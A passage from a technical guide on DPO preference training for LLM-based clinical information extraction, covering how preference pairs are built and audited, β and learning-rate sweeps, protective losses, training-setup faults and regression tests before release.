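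Huang and Goyal's chat experiments mostly support this choice. They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on pairs from different sources and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a GPT-4 model, after correcting for length. This win rate rose from 12.6% before training to 22.4% with pairs of the model's own answers, and to between 15.5% and 15.9% with pairs from a single other model. A smaller Llama model, however, did slightly better with pairs written by Gemma 2 9B than with its own.

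In the study's worst datasets, the chosen answer always came from one model and the rejected answer from another. Training on them lowered the smaller Llama model's win rate from 14.2% to 10.3%. The researchers found consistent differences in style between the two sources, such as more emojis in the chosen answers, and the trained models picked up these differences. Extraction teams can make a similar mistake by always pairing a chosen human annotation with a rejected model answer. If annotators write "Metformin" and the model writes "metformin", DPO can lower its loss by learning the difference in capitalisation. Formatting both answers with the same code removes most such differences.

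Chuang and colleagues collected the model's own errors from the same 200 dental notes they had used for SFT. A model makes fewer, and perhaps different, mistakes on notes it has trained on. A safer method is to split the notes into five parts, train an SFT model on four of them and collect its errors on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been held out once.

Faulty annotation is the other problem. Pairs built from the model's errors come only from cases where the model and the annotator disagree, and sometimes the annotator is wrong. The dentists' agreement with one another rose from 61.8% to 85.3% over three rounds of annotation, with group reviews in between. Suppose 2% of sentences are annotated wrongly but the model gets them right, and the model errs on 10% of the rest. Out of every 100 sentences, the annotation is then wrong in 2 and the model is wrong in 9.8, so about 17% of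 the pairs would train the model to prefer a wrong answer.

Constructed near misses let the team control the type of error and include rare ones. However, the model might never make the constructed mistake. Training would then push down an answer that is already very unlikely, which makes squeezing worse. This may be why TAB-PO did better with errors sampled from the model's own confusions than with errors selected by experts. Using the experts' choices lowered F1 by 1.25 points on codes and 2.38 on SciERC relations.

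A near-miss rejected answer can also be too similar to the chosen one. In the March version, Fodeh and colleagues varied the size of the edits for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Rejected answers that differed from the chosen ones by an average of 15.8% of tokens raised mean F1 by 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 points when the difference was 7.7%. Using several different rejected answers for each input may also help. Going from one to three raised F1 on codes by 3.15 points, but the gain on SciERC entities and relations was below 0.6. More pairs can also mean more training steps, so variety may not fully explain these gains.

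Random wrong answers are easy to generate, but Tanna and Jindal's results on medical questions suggest that a capable model learns little from them. Deliberately broken formats, like those Alyafeai and colleagues used, can help fix a model that often writes invalid records. If the model's format is already reliable, these examples add more very unlikely answers that training then makes even less likely.

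A different, weaker model is another easy source of rejected answers. Hossain and Karmaker used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write the rejected answers for all their models. When it produced nothing suitable, they generated wrong content similar in length and structure to the correct answer. DPO performed poorly in their experiments, but this may be due more to the missing SFT stage and the low learning rate than to the source of the errors.

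For most extraction teams, the model's own errors on unseen notes are the best starting point, and constructed near misses can fill gaps. This advice rests mainly on chat experiments and the work of one extraction group. No published extraction study has compared all these sources under otherwise equal conditions.

### Scoring and weighting pairs

Huang and Goyal propose a score for choosing among candidate pairs. DCRM (distance-calibrated reward margin) divides the difference in quality between two answers by how much they differ overall:

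DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here r is the difference in reward, e the number of token edits and p the absolute difference in log-probability under the starting model. A high DCRM means that much of the difference between the answers is in quality. Across the datasets tested, average DCRM correlated with the improvement in win rate at 0.59, somewhat more strongly than any of its three components did.

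For extraction, a team could replace the reward with F1. In the opening metformin example, the correct list has an F1 of 1 and the over-long list 0.67, so r would be 0.33. But the formula gives near misses extremely high scores because e is tiny, and the chat data contain nothing comparable. The formula could also rank pairs in the opposite order from CHES, which flags pairs whose answers the model represents similarly. Nobody has tested which ranking works better on extraction pairs.

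*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO worked worse on chat pairs whose two answers had similar quality ratings than on pairs with a clear winner. These difficult pairs became useful when the researchers ran DPO on the easy pairs first and then SFT on the chosen answers from the difficult ones. DPO may still work on some near misses in extraction, because a small edit can be a serious error. Changing *allergy* to *taken*, for example, produces a pair with a clear winner. The added SFT step is less useful to extraction teams, which have usually already trained the model on those same correct answers.

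GAW-PO keeps every pair but weakens the penalty on parts of the rejected answer. For each rejected token, Dutulescu and colleagues compute the gradient that would make it more likely. They take the inner product of this gradient with the gradient for the chosen answer and with the average gradient for all chosen answers, then keep the larger value. A high value means pushing the token down would also make correct answers less likely, so the token receives a lower weight. The weights can range from about 0.27 to 0.73, whereas plain DPO gives every token a weight of 1.

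In the shared opening of an extraction pair, GAW-PO would keep chosen tokens at a weight of 1, so the upward push on the shared tokens would outweigh the downward push instead of cancelling it. This resembles a mild form of SFT and might protect a token the model is unsure of, such as *penicillin*. Dutulescu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, but not extraction. GAW-PO beat DPO by 0.97 points on average.

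### When most rejected answers list too much

Preference pairs that are each sound can still train a model to end lists too early. Suppose the rejected answer lists too much in 90 of 100 pairs and misses an item in the other 10. By ending every list earlier, whatever the items are, the model can raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one in the 90 pairs. This has the opposite effect in the other 10, but they have less influence on training because there are fewer of them.

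If the shift affects every pair equally, it can lower the average DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.325 without the model learning which items are wrong. With an even mix, the same shift cannot lower the loss at all. A lopsided mix therefore makes under-extraction an easy way to lower the loss, and at the extreme the model returns nothing.

The dental study is the obvious test of this explanation, because Chuang and colleagues built its preference pairs to correct over-extraction. The second column of the table gives each SFT model's ratio of wrong items to missed items, estimated from precision and recall on the test notes. The third column gives the lowest loss that a blanket shift could reach at that ratio. The last two columns give the number of items returned for every 100 in the notes.

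| Model | Wrong items per missed item | Lowest loss from a blanket shift | Items returned, SFT | Items returned, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3 | 0.685 | 111 | 1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1.4 | 0.679 | 112 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 0.615 | 121 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.5 | 0.530 | 144 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.3 | 0.437 | 145 | 84 |

All five models returned too many items before DPO and too few after it. Even the four that improved lost between 0.06 and 0.14 of recall. Of these four, only OLMo-2 7B kept most of the recall it gained in SFT, although Chuang and colleagues write that DPO largely preserved those gains. Qwen2.5 14B kept about a quarter of its gain, and the other two ended below their recall before any fine-tuning. The explanation predicts this general decline. Among the four, the two Qwen models had the most lopsided mixes and the largest drops in items returned.

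The mix of errors alone does not explain why Gemma collapsed. Its mix was the most balanced of the five, so a blanket shift would have reduced its loss by less than 0.01, yet the model almost stopped returning items. OLMo-2 7B had nearly the same mix and improved.

These figures are estimates from the test notes, not counts of the training pairs. Gemma may have made a different mix of errors on the 200 training notes. Items also differ from pairs, since one wrong answer can contain several errors. Counting the actual pairs for Gemma and OLMo-2 7B would show whether their mixes were as similar as the estimates suggest.

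The dental system's screening step may partly explain the collapse. The system first asks the model whether a sentence contains the target item, using up to three prompts, and extracts items only if more than half of the answers are yes. If DPO had shifted Gemma towards "no" at this step, its recall would have collapsed even if it could still extract items correctly. Its precision of 0.910 on the few items it returned is consistent with this explanation. Chuang and colleagues do not say whether the preference pairs included answers to the screening question, so this is a conjecture, but anyone with the trained model could test it by skipping the screening step.

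TAB-PO provides some further evidence that a one-sided set doesn't always cause a collapse. When Fodeh and colleagues used rejected answers with an extra record instead of ones with a wrong label, F1 on codes fell by only 0.48 points. However, the barrier was active in that run and may have prevented a larger drop.

The researchers recommend matching the mix of errors to the SFT model's weakness, with more missing-record errors if precision exceeds recall and more extra-record and wrong-label errors if recall exceeds precision. All five dental models had higher recall than precision after SFT, so this rule would have favoured over-extraction errors for Gemma too. A team that follows the rule should also keep a good number of pairs that penalise missed items.

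### Auditing a pair set

A team can check its preference pairs in an afternoon, before training begins. No study has established safe limits for these measures, so they are most useful for finding defects and comparing pair sets.

1. **Read 100 pairs chosen at random.** Check each chosen answer against the text, and correct or discard the pair if the annotation is wrong. Then run the evaluation's own matching rule on both answers. If "metformin 500 mg" counts as correct in the evaluation, a pair that rejects it in favour of "metformin" trains the model on a difference that the score ignores.
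2. **Count the error types.** Sort the rejected answers into extra items, missing items, wrong labels, broken format and mixtures of these. Then calculate how often the shorter answer is the chosen one. If that is true of 90% of the pairs, the model can get 90% of them right without reading the text, and the team should add pairs in which the rejected answer misses an item.
3. **Count the empty answers on both sides.** Compare the number of pairs with an empty chosen answer to the number with an empty rejected answer. The first group makes the empty list more likely and the second makes it less likely. Where the first is much larger, the team can take sentences that contain an item and pair the correct list with an empty one.
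4. **Measure the difference in length.** Subtract the length of the chosen answer from that of the rejected one, in tokens, and look at the whole distribution as well as the average. DPO adds up log-probabilities over tokens, so a few very long rejected answers can dominate the updates. Correct answers in PV-Miner alone range from 35 to 1,140 tokens.
5. **Measure the edit distance.** Express it as a share of the chosen answer's length. A distance of zero means that the two answers are identical and the pair is useless, while a very large one often means that the model's output was cut off or belongs to another input. Edit distance did not predict falling probabilities in the experiments by Razin and colleagues, so a small value is no reason to delete a pair. The closest pairs are the ones to follow during the pilot, by recording the log-probability of each deciding token in the chosen answer.

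## Choosing the loss, its strength and the training settings

Once the pairs are ready, a team has to choose a loss, a value of β and a learning rate. Libraries supply defaults, but these mostly come from work on chat. On one extraction task, the default β ruined the model's performance, while a value four times higher worked well.

### A collapse at the default β

*PrivSTRUCT* (Silva, Mahanti and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to list the section headings of app privacy policies from unformatted text and mark each one as a main heading or a subheading. It split 675 policies into segments of up to 512 tokens and kept the roughly 6,000 segments where Llama's list differed from GPT-5's. GPT-5's list became the chosen answer and Llama's the rejected one. The study skipped SFT to save work.

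At β = 0.1, the default in the TRL library, the trained model no longer found meaningful headings. Results were still unstable at 0.2, and 0.4 was the best of the five values tried. This fits the earlier arithmetic, which showed that a lower β lets the model drift further. The 3.5 billion-fold change in relative probability at β = 0.1 shrinks to 59,049-fold at 0.2 and 243-fold at 0.4.

The evidence for a β of 0.4 is weak. Silva and colleagues report no F1 score for this task. They compared values of β by the number of headings found and the amount of text between them, then judged the output by eye. Across 75 test policies, they preferred GPT-5's list in 38 cases, the DPO model's in 32 and the original Llama's in 5. They had used the same 75 policies to choose β, which biases the result in the DPO model's favour.

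Skipping SFT and always taking the chosen answers from another model may also have contributed to the collapse. A higher β could simply have limited the damage from these two decisions. Nobody has tested whether the default β would have been safe after SFT.

### Sweeps that favour other values

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, found a very different best value of β. The study ran DPO on Mistral 7B at 13 values from 0.0005 to 0.1, starting from the same base model each time. It used three logic questions to test whether the model gave a right answer more probability per token than a wrong one. On average, the model did so only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. At 0.009, wrong answers got slightly more on average, and near the edges of this band, which answer got more depended on the random seed. Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B showed no such band.

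These scores are too noisy to justify recommending β = 0.01. Within the band they ranged from +0.04 to +0.16, while the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.13 at β = 0.006, where Pollanen measured it. At β = 0.010, one of the three questions scored +2.38 and the other two scored below zero.

Four further probes tested output format, which matters more for extraction. Their average fell from +4.44 at the lowest β to −1.24 at the highest. At β = 0.010, the average was negative only because one probe, on true-or-false answers, scored −4.48. The other three, which tested JSON, averaged +0.29.

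Pollanen describes a larger β as stronger pressure from the preferences, whereas it is usually described as a tighter hold on the reference model. The update formula supports both descriptions. The push is proportional to βσ(−u), so a larger β multiplies the push but also makes σ(−u) shrink sooner as the gap between the answers grows. TRL's default optimiser, AdamW, cancels much of the increase in the push because it rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients. A larger β should therefore usually mean less drift in a long run, though in a short run the gap may not grow enough for the difference to show.

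Other sweeps add to the disagreement. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) covers a model trained on legal text, and *DiffCoT* (2026) covers mathematics. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a small model learned from its own rankings of correct solutions to arithmetic problems. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) covers five sizes of Qwen3 trained on general preference data.

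| Study and task | Model | β tried | Best β | A poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues, headings | Llama 3.1 8B | Five values | 0.4 | Collapse at 0.1 |
| Pollanen, logic probes | Mistral 7B | 0.0005 to 0.1 | About 0.01 | Wrong answers favoured on average |
| *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* | Ministral 8B | 0.01 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.6 points lower at 0.01 |
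| *DiffCoT*, mathematics | Qwen3 4B, Llama 3 8B | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 to 3.0 points lower at 0.05 |
| *Learning from Saturated Data*, arithmetic | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.1 to 5 | 5 | 5.1% correct at 0.1, against 10.6% before training |
| Feng and Yang, matching questions | GPT-2 | Several values | 0.2 | Small differences |
| Mahadik and colleagues, general benchmarks | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 0.01 upwards | 0.01 | Worst settings below the SFT model |

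An older edition of Hugging Face's TRL manual gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for β. The best values in the table run from 0.01 to 5, and both extremes were at the edge of what the researchers tried. No value of β is safe in every setting. Where the preferences are unreliable, as they probably were in the arithmetic study, a high β may help mainly by stopping the model from learning much from them. Even at β = 5, the arithmetic model scored below its SFT counterpart.

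### A small sweep scored on the task

Poorly chosen training settings can lower a model's performance by more than DPO raises it. Mahadik and colleagues rated versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by comparing their chat replies with those of other models. The best and worst combinations of β and learning rate were 295 rating points apart, which means the best would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over SFT was 176 points.

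Choosing the configuration with the lowest loss on held-out pairs worked poorly. On a scale where 0 is the best configuration and 1 the worst, the configurations chosen this way averaged 0.53 for the combined benchmark score. One reason is that the loss depends directly on β. If training has widened the gap between two answers by 10 log units, the loss is 0.313 at β = 0.1 and 0.018 at β = 0.4, although the change in the model is the same. Comparing only runs with equal β did not solve the problem, because the correlation between loss and benchmark scores still changed sign from one model size to another.

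Settings also transferred badly between model sizes and preference datasets. Across nine shared configurations, the chat rankings for the 0.6B and 1.7B models were roughly the reverse of those for the 4B, 8B and 14B models. For both the 8B and 14B models, the configuration that performed best with the first preference dataset was the worst of the nine with the second.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, held the settings fixed and changed the data. Preference pairs about code cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on school science questions from 54.95 to 45.05, while Qwen2.5 7B's rose slightly from 59.22 to 59.56 with the same pairs. Llama's average over all benchmarks barely changed, from 50.09 to 50.16, because gains on code offset the loss. An extraction team can miss a similar loss if it looks only at a micro average.

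A full sweep of every setting is too expensive for most small teams, but early results can narrow the choice. Mahadik and colleagues compared rankings about 30% of the way through training with the final ones. The rank correlation was 0.85 or higher for the three smaller models, 0.76 for the 8B model and 0.63 for the 14B model. For the 4B model, the leader at that point also won at the end. A team could therefore proceed as follows:

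1. Try β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 and 2, each with two learning rates, such as 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for a LoRA run. This gives eight runs.
2. Start every run from the same SFT model and set the learning-rate schedule for the full length, but pause at 30%. The early results in the study came from full-length schedules, so a shorter schedule that decays to zero is a different test.
3. Score each run on development notes with the decoding method planned for real use, and compare F1 and recall with the SFT model's.
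4. Finish the two best runs and repeat both with another seed. If the best β lies at the end of the range, extend the range.

These starting values are a judgement based on scattered evidence, and no extraction study has tested this grid. The learning rate belongs in the sweep because it can have as large an effect as β. In the legal study, raising it from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ improved accuracy from 70.5% to 73.7%, while 5 × 10⁻⁵ caused gradient spikes on pairs involving refusals. A plain grid is enough for a search this small. In simulations by Mahadik and colleagues, adaptive search methods beat random choice only with a much larger budget.

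As with any short pilot, a run that looks healthy at 30% can still collapse later, so the finalists need monitoring to the end.

If a run is going badly, it is also better to restart from the SFT model than to raise or lower β partway through. Pollanen trained Mistral 7B for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then for 200 at 0.01. The model's average logic score over five seeds was −0.12, compared with +0.29 after 200 steps at 0.01 alone. The model trained at both values had twice as much training, and there was no run with 400 steps at 0.01, so the earlier β may not be the cause of the lower score.

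### Losses that protect the chosen answer

Some losses directly limit the fall in the chosen answer's probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* compares several of them on Pythia-410M, using 5,000 pairs of chat replies. The table shows the average change in log-probability from the SFT model. "Unrelated answers" are responses outside the preference pair.

| Loss | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Unrelated answers |
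|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

A fall of 11.90 log units makes a whole answer about 147,000 times less likely. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, the same fall would lower each token's probability by only about 11%, so the output can change much less than the total implies. DPO also raised the model's most probable outputs by 5.85 log units, which is consistent with the squeezing effect.

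DPO-Shift weakens the push against rejected answers by a common factor, and it changed little here. IPO's fixed target for the gap between chosen and rejected answers nearly stopped the fall in the chosen answers' log-probability. Cal-DPO, which pulls the implied rewards towards fixed targets, reversed the fall. Ren and Sutherland tested a different remedy, training on both chosen and rejected answers during SFT, but in this experiment the chosen answers still lost 12.20 log units with it.

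Gate-DPO is the paper's own method. It multiplies the rejected answer's log term by a gate between 0 and 1, which closes as that answer becomes unlikely:

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

Here, s is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. At s = 0.20 the gate is almost fully open, at 0.10 it is half open, and near zero it is almost closed.

This gate could fail on near-miss pairs. Suppose a rejected record has 29 tokens at a probability of 0.99 and one wrong label at 0.001. Their geometric mean is 0.79, so the gate stays open and training keeps lowering the label's probability, even though it is already very low. A second version of the gate uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, but that is 0.99 in this example, so it would stay open too.

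The benefit also depends on how much harm plain DPO does. On the same chat data, plain DPO lowered the likelihood of chosen answers by 6.24 log units in Qwen1.5 7B but by only 0.06 in Llama 7B. The paper's test of actual replies covered just 30 prompts, on which the gated versions had win rates of 52.0% to 68.7%. The paper includes no extraction scores.

A loss that protects likelihood in one setting can fail the task in another, as IPO did in the clinical test by Fodeh and colleagues. One hazard is the size of IPO's target gap, which is 1/(2β), or 5 log units at β = 0.1. If the software averages log-probabilities over tokens before comparing the gap with this target, a 100-token answer needs a total gap of 500 log units. A pair that differs in one label could hardly reach that without extreme changes to the model. It is unknown whether this happened in the clinical runs, but a team should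 check how its library computes the gap and run a new sweep of β.

Moving to GRPO is no guaranteed escape, since Qwen2.5 7B collapsed under it on medical questions.

### Adding an SFT term

A simpler protection is to add an ordinary SFT term, α × (−log πθ(y+|x)), to the DPO loss, where α sets its weight. This term pushes up the probability of the chosen answer regardless of what happens to the rejected one.

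Let c = βσ(−u), the size of DPO's push. With the added term, a small step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to:

- chosen answer: (c + α) g+·g+ − c g+·g−
- rejected answer: (c + α) g+·g− − c g−·g−

In the earlier example, where both answers became less likely, g+ = (1, 0) and g− = (2, 1). At the start of training with β = 0.1, c is 0.05.

| Weight α | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
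|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050 | −0.150 | +0.100 |
| 0.075 | +0.025 | 0 | +0.025 |
| 0.15 | +0.100 | +0.150 | −0.050 |

A moderate weight on the SFT term keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling. A larger weight also raises the rejected answer's probability, because the two answers' gradients point in similar directions, and the gap between the answers then narrows. The right weight also changes during training. The coefficient c on the preference gradient shrinks as the gap grows, so an SFT term with a fixed weight makes up a growing share of the update.

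The effect of α depends on the rest of the formula. If the software averages the SFT term over 100 tokens but sums DPO's log-probabilities, a weight of 1 acts like 0.01 in this calculation, too small to stop the fall. AgileRL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* page, the manual for another training library, lists an SFT term with a weight of 1.0 as standard. TRL defaults to plain DPO, to which a team can add a weighted SFT loss, so two teams that both report "DPO with β = 0.1" may have trained on different objectives.

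In *Learning from Saturated Data*, adding an SFT term to the loss prevented a drop in accuracy on one task but could not make up for misleading comparisons on another. The paper tests a loss that ranks several answers to a question and adds SFT on the best one. On hard arithmetic problems, the full loss raised accuracy from 10.63% to 39.75%, while training without the SFT term lowered it to 6.69%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 67.83% to 55.43% even with the SFT term. The small model had ranked the GSM8K answers itself, and its rankings tended to disagree with those of a much stronger judge.

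A further risk in extraction is that an SFT term raises the probability of returning an empty list if many of the chosen answers are empty. A team could apply the term only to pairs whose correct list contains an item, but this is untested and could bring back some of the false items that the pairs were meant to remove.

### Faults outside the loss

Sometimes the loss is sound but another part of the training setup damages the model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, called experts. It chooses 6 of 64 experts in most layers, so it uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters per token.

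During earlier training, two mechanisms spread the work evenly across the experts. One adds a small term to the loss, and the other adjusts a bias for each expert between steps. When the team ran DPO with both active, the DPO loss converged but accuracy dropped below that of the SFT model. The same recipe did not cause this drop in a dense model, which has no experts to choose between.

Liu, Ranjan and colleagues suspected that the balancing mechanisms were updating too fast for DPO. DPO used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, far below the 10⁻⁴ used for SFT, but the balancing mechanisms kept settings meant for the faster stages. For example, the bias was updated at a separate rate of 10⁻³. The top expert differed from the SFT model's choice for 54% of tokens with balancing on, but only 5% with it off. They report that with balancing off, DPO improved the replies while preserving reasoning. They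 give no benchmark scores for the failed run, so the size of the drop is unknown.

Dense models need different checks, starting with the reference model. If a team doesn't supply one, TRL uses the model as it was before DPO, according to Hugging Face's current manual page, *DPO Trainer*. To continue training an SFT adapter, a team loads the model with that adapter set as trainable and passes it to the trainer without requesting a new adapter. In older versions, a LoRA run used the model without its adapter as the reference, as alvarobartt explained in a GitHub discussion. If the team had not merged the SFT adapter into the weights, the reference was the model from before SFT.

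The first loss value can reveal that the original model was used as the reference instead of the SFT model. Suppose SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and that of the rejected answer by 4. With the original model as the reference and β = 0.1, u starts at 0.6 instead of 0. The loss then starts at 0.437 instead of 0.693, and the push is 29% weaker, as though the model had already learned part of the preference through DPO. Loading the reference at a different numerical precision from the trained model can also shift the first value, though usually by much less.

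The prepared text deserves the same attention:

- **Truncation.** TRL can cut examples at a maximum length. If the cut falls before the point where a chosen and a rejected list differ, the two become identical and the pair teaches nothing. A team should count the examples that exceed the limit and read some of them after the cut.
- **The end of the answer.** If a tokenizer has no padding token to fill out short examples, TRL uses the end-of-text token instead. Anyone who writes custom code to ignore padding should check that it doesn't also ignore the real end of the answer, because the model has to learn where a list stops.
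- **The prompt format.** TRL applies the model's chat template automatically to examples stored as conversations. With plain text, the team should make sure that the prompts match those used in SFT and in the clinic.

Training with the learning rate set to zero tests much of this at once. The saved model should give the same answers as the SFT model, and any difference points to a fault in loading, merging or saving. None of these faults is known to be connected to the collapse in the dental study.

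### Settings to record and a rule for stopping

Many published DPO results are hard to interpret because the settings are incomplete. For every run, including failed ones, a team should keep:

- the exact SFT model, the reference model and whether the SFT add-on was merged
- the loss, β, the weight of any SFT term, and whether each part sums or averages over tokens
- the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the number of steps and the random seed
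- the LoRA rank, the numerical precision and the library version
- the maximum length, the prompt template and a fixed copy of the preference pairs
- the first loss value, and the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers throughout the run

Log-probabilities help to explain a failure, but the decision to stop training should be based on the task score, because a growing preference margin can accompany worse performance. Across Pollanen's 13 runs of Llama 2 7B, the margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, accuracy levelled off halfway through training on randomly chosen pairs, but the margin kept growing.

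TRL accepts custom code for monitoring and early stopping, as Hugging Face documents, so a team can automate a rule like this one:

1. Before training, run the SFT model on development notes with about 200 sentences that contain an item. Record its F1 and the share of those sentences for which it returns at least one correct item.
2. Repeat the test on each saved copy of the model during training.
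3. Stop if that share falls by 10 points or more, or if F1 is below the SFT model's on two saved copies in a row.
4. Keep the copy with the highest F1 if it beats the SFT model. Otherwise, keep the SFT model.

The 10-point limit is a practical choice. If the SFT model succeeds on 60% of 200 sentences, the standard error of that figure is about 3.5 points, so a much tighter limit would stop some healthy runs. Because the winning copy is the best of many scored on these notes, its F1 there will tend to be too high, partly through luck. The decision to release it needs notes that were not used in the selection.

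## Testing for a regression before release

A regression is a drop in task performance from the previous version of the model that is larger than chance would explain. A collapse shows up within minutes on a handful of texts, but detecting a two-point loss can take thousands of labelled items. It therefore makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work and stop at the first clear failure.

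### Monitoring the training run

DPO software usually logs the loss, the margin and the preference accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the chosen answer has a higher reward than the rejected one. All three depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so they can improve while both answers become less likely. A team should therefore log the two rewards separately.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) shows how misleading the usual figures can be. Tang trained Qwen3.5 9B to handle customer-service requests with software tools, using 161 preference pairs and 16 combinations of settings. The table gives three of these combinations. The rejected reward is the chosen reward minus the margin.

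| Setting | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Preference accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.20, 100 steps | +0.03 | −2.80 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Best average score of the 16 |
| β = 0.20, 150 steps | −0.28 | −4.21 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| β = 0.15, 150 steps, higher learning rate | −1.16 | −6.21 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Severe forgetting on airline and retail tasks |

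Of these three, the model with the largest margin and the highest preference accuracy could no longer do two of its four kinds of task. A smaller margin can also accompany a better training run, as with the gated loss in *Gradient-Gated DPO*.

Tang recommends keeping models whose chosen reward stays positive. The evidence comes from one model, and its reward was only just above zero at the best setting. The two settings that failed also trained for longer, so a negative reward may only reflect how long a run has trained. As in the pilot, a negative value is a reason to test the model sooner rather than to reject it.

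Loss on held-out examples is also an unreliable substitute for a task score. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports three SFT runs in which this loss was lowest near step 600. One model reached its best task accuracy there, but the other two reached theirs at step 1,396. For DPO, the same project saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and chose one by its accuracy on development tasks. Extraction teams can choose checkpoints the same way using F1 and recall, which the stopping rule already requires.

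### A quick check on 50 texts

The team should test the exact file it plans to release, after any merging or compression. To do this, the team takes one text from each of 50 documents, marks one target item in each text, and counts how many of those items the model finds.

If the model's true recall were still 0.6, the chance of finding ten or fewer would be about one in 100 million, and the chance of finding 20 or fewer would be about three in 1,000. But the check can't detect small losses, because the standard error at this sample size is about 7 points.

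A regression test has to use the prompts and decoding method planned for real use. Tang first trained a model without the planning prompt it would receive in use, and its average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. A test that also left out the prompt could have missed this drop.

### Counting items and empty answers

Testers can detect a model that returns little or nothing, even without labelled data, by measuring the number of items it returns per document and the share of its answers that are empty. After its collapse in the dental study, Gemma 2 9B returned only about one item in every 15 notes, so the number of items per document would have revealed the problem immediately.

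A fall in the number of items returned isn't always bad, since the dental models that improved also returned fewer items than before. The dentists in the study by Chuang and colleagues marked 6.0 items per note. A rate like this, taken from a labelled sample, is a better basis for comparison than the SFT model's output.

The share of empty answers also limits how many of the texts containing an item the model can get right. Suppose a labelled sample shows that 5% of texts contain an item, and the model returns something for only 1% of texts. It must have missed every item in at least four-fifths of the texts that contain one, even if every item it returns is correct.

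Neither count will detect a model that returns the right number of wrong items. Unreadable outputs also need a separate count, because if the software turns them into empty lists, formatting errors will look like cases where the model extracted nothing.

### When silence scores well

Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts, and 50 of them contain one item each. A working model finds the item in 40 of those 50 and returns one false item in 60 of the other 950. A silent model answers "none" for every text.

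| | Silent model | Working model |
|---|---|---|
| Texts answered correctly | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Recall | 0 | 0.80 |
| Precision | Undefined | 0.40 |
| F1 over all items | 0 | 0.53 |

The silent model scores best on accuracy and would also score best under some versions of F1. If the software computes F1 for each text, gives a score of 1 when both lists are empty, and then averages the scores, the silent model gets 0.95.

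*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) reports a real case of this mistake. Aggarwal trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unpredictable questions and answer the rest. Before training, Aggarwal set a target of +42 for the percentage of right actions minus the percentage of wrong ones. The test set turned out to have 216 unpredictable questions and 72 answerable ones, so a model that declined everything would score 75 − 25 = +50. Aggarwal dropped the measure and advises reporting what such trivial strategies would score. An extraction team can find the equivalent score by running a file of empty lists through its scoring software.

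Removing most of the empty texts would inflate precision, which depends on how common they are. The working model returns a false item in about 6% of empty texts. On a balanced set of 50 texts with an item and 50 without, it would return about three false items, and its precision would appear to be 0.93 instead of 0.40. Chuang and colleagues kept sentences with nothing to extract at their natural frequency in the validation set. A release test should do the same, and should score individual items rather than whole texts.

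### The full comparison

The full test needs labelled documents that were not used to train the models, build the pairs or choose the settings. The team should run the DPO model, the SFT model and the original instruction-tuned model on these documents. The original is needed because SFT can itself reduce performance, as it did for Gemma 2 9B on the dental notes. A later model could have scored higher than that SFT model and still been worse than the original.

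Precision and recall should be reported separately, because F1 can rise while one of them falls. In the dental study, DPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 from 0.759 to 0.806. Precision rose from 0.694 to 0.948, but recall fell from 0.838 to 0.701, so the model missed about 30 of every 100 items instead of 16. The gain in precision may be worth the extra missed items in a research database, but it may not be in a list of drug allergies.

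The results also need breaking down by entity type, which can leave few mentions of each type. If a new model lost five of the nine mentions of race in the dental test set and gained none, an exact test would still give p = 0.06. For types this rare, the team can read every case or look for more documents that contain them.

Systems with several stages need a test of each stage alone. A majority vote between prompts, like the one in the dental system's screening step, can magnify a change in the model. If three prompts each said yes to 90% of the relevant sentences, independently of one another, 97% would pass. If that rate fell to 30%, only 22% would pass. (Real prompts tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the effect.)

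To test screening and extraction separately, the team first measures how many relevant sentences pass the screening vote. It then runs the extraction prompts on all the relevant sentences, skipping the vote. If extraction works well there but the full system finds little, the problem is in the screening. Chuang and colleagues didn't test the two stages separately.

### Paired tests

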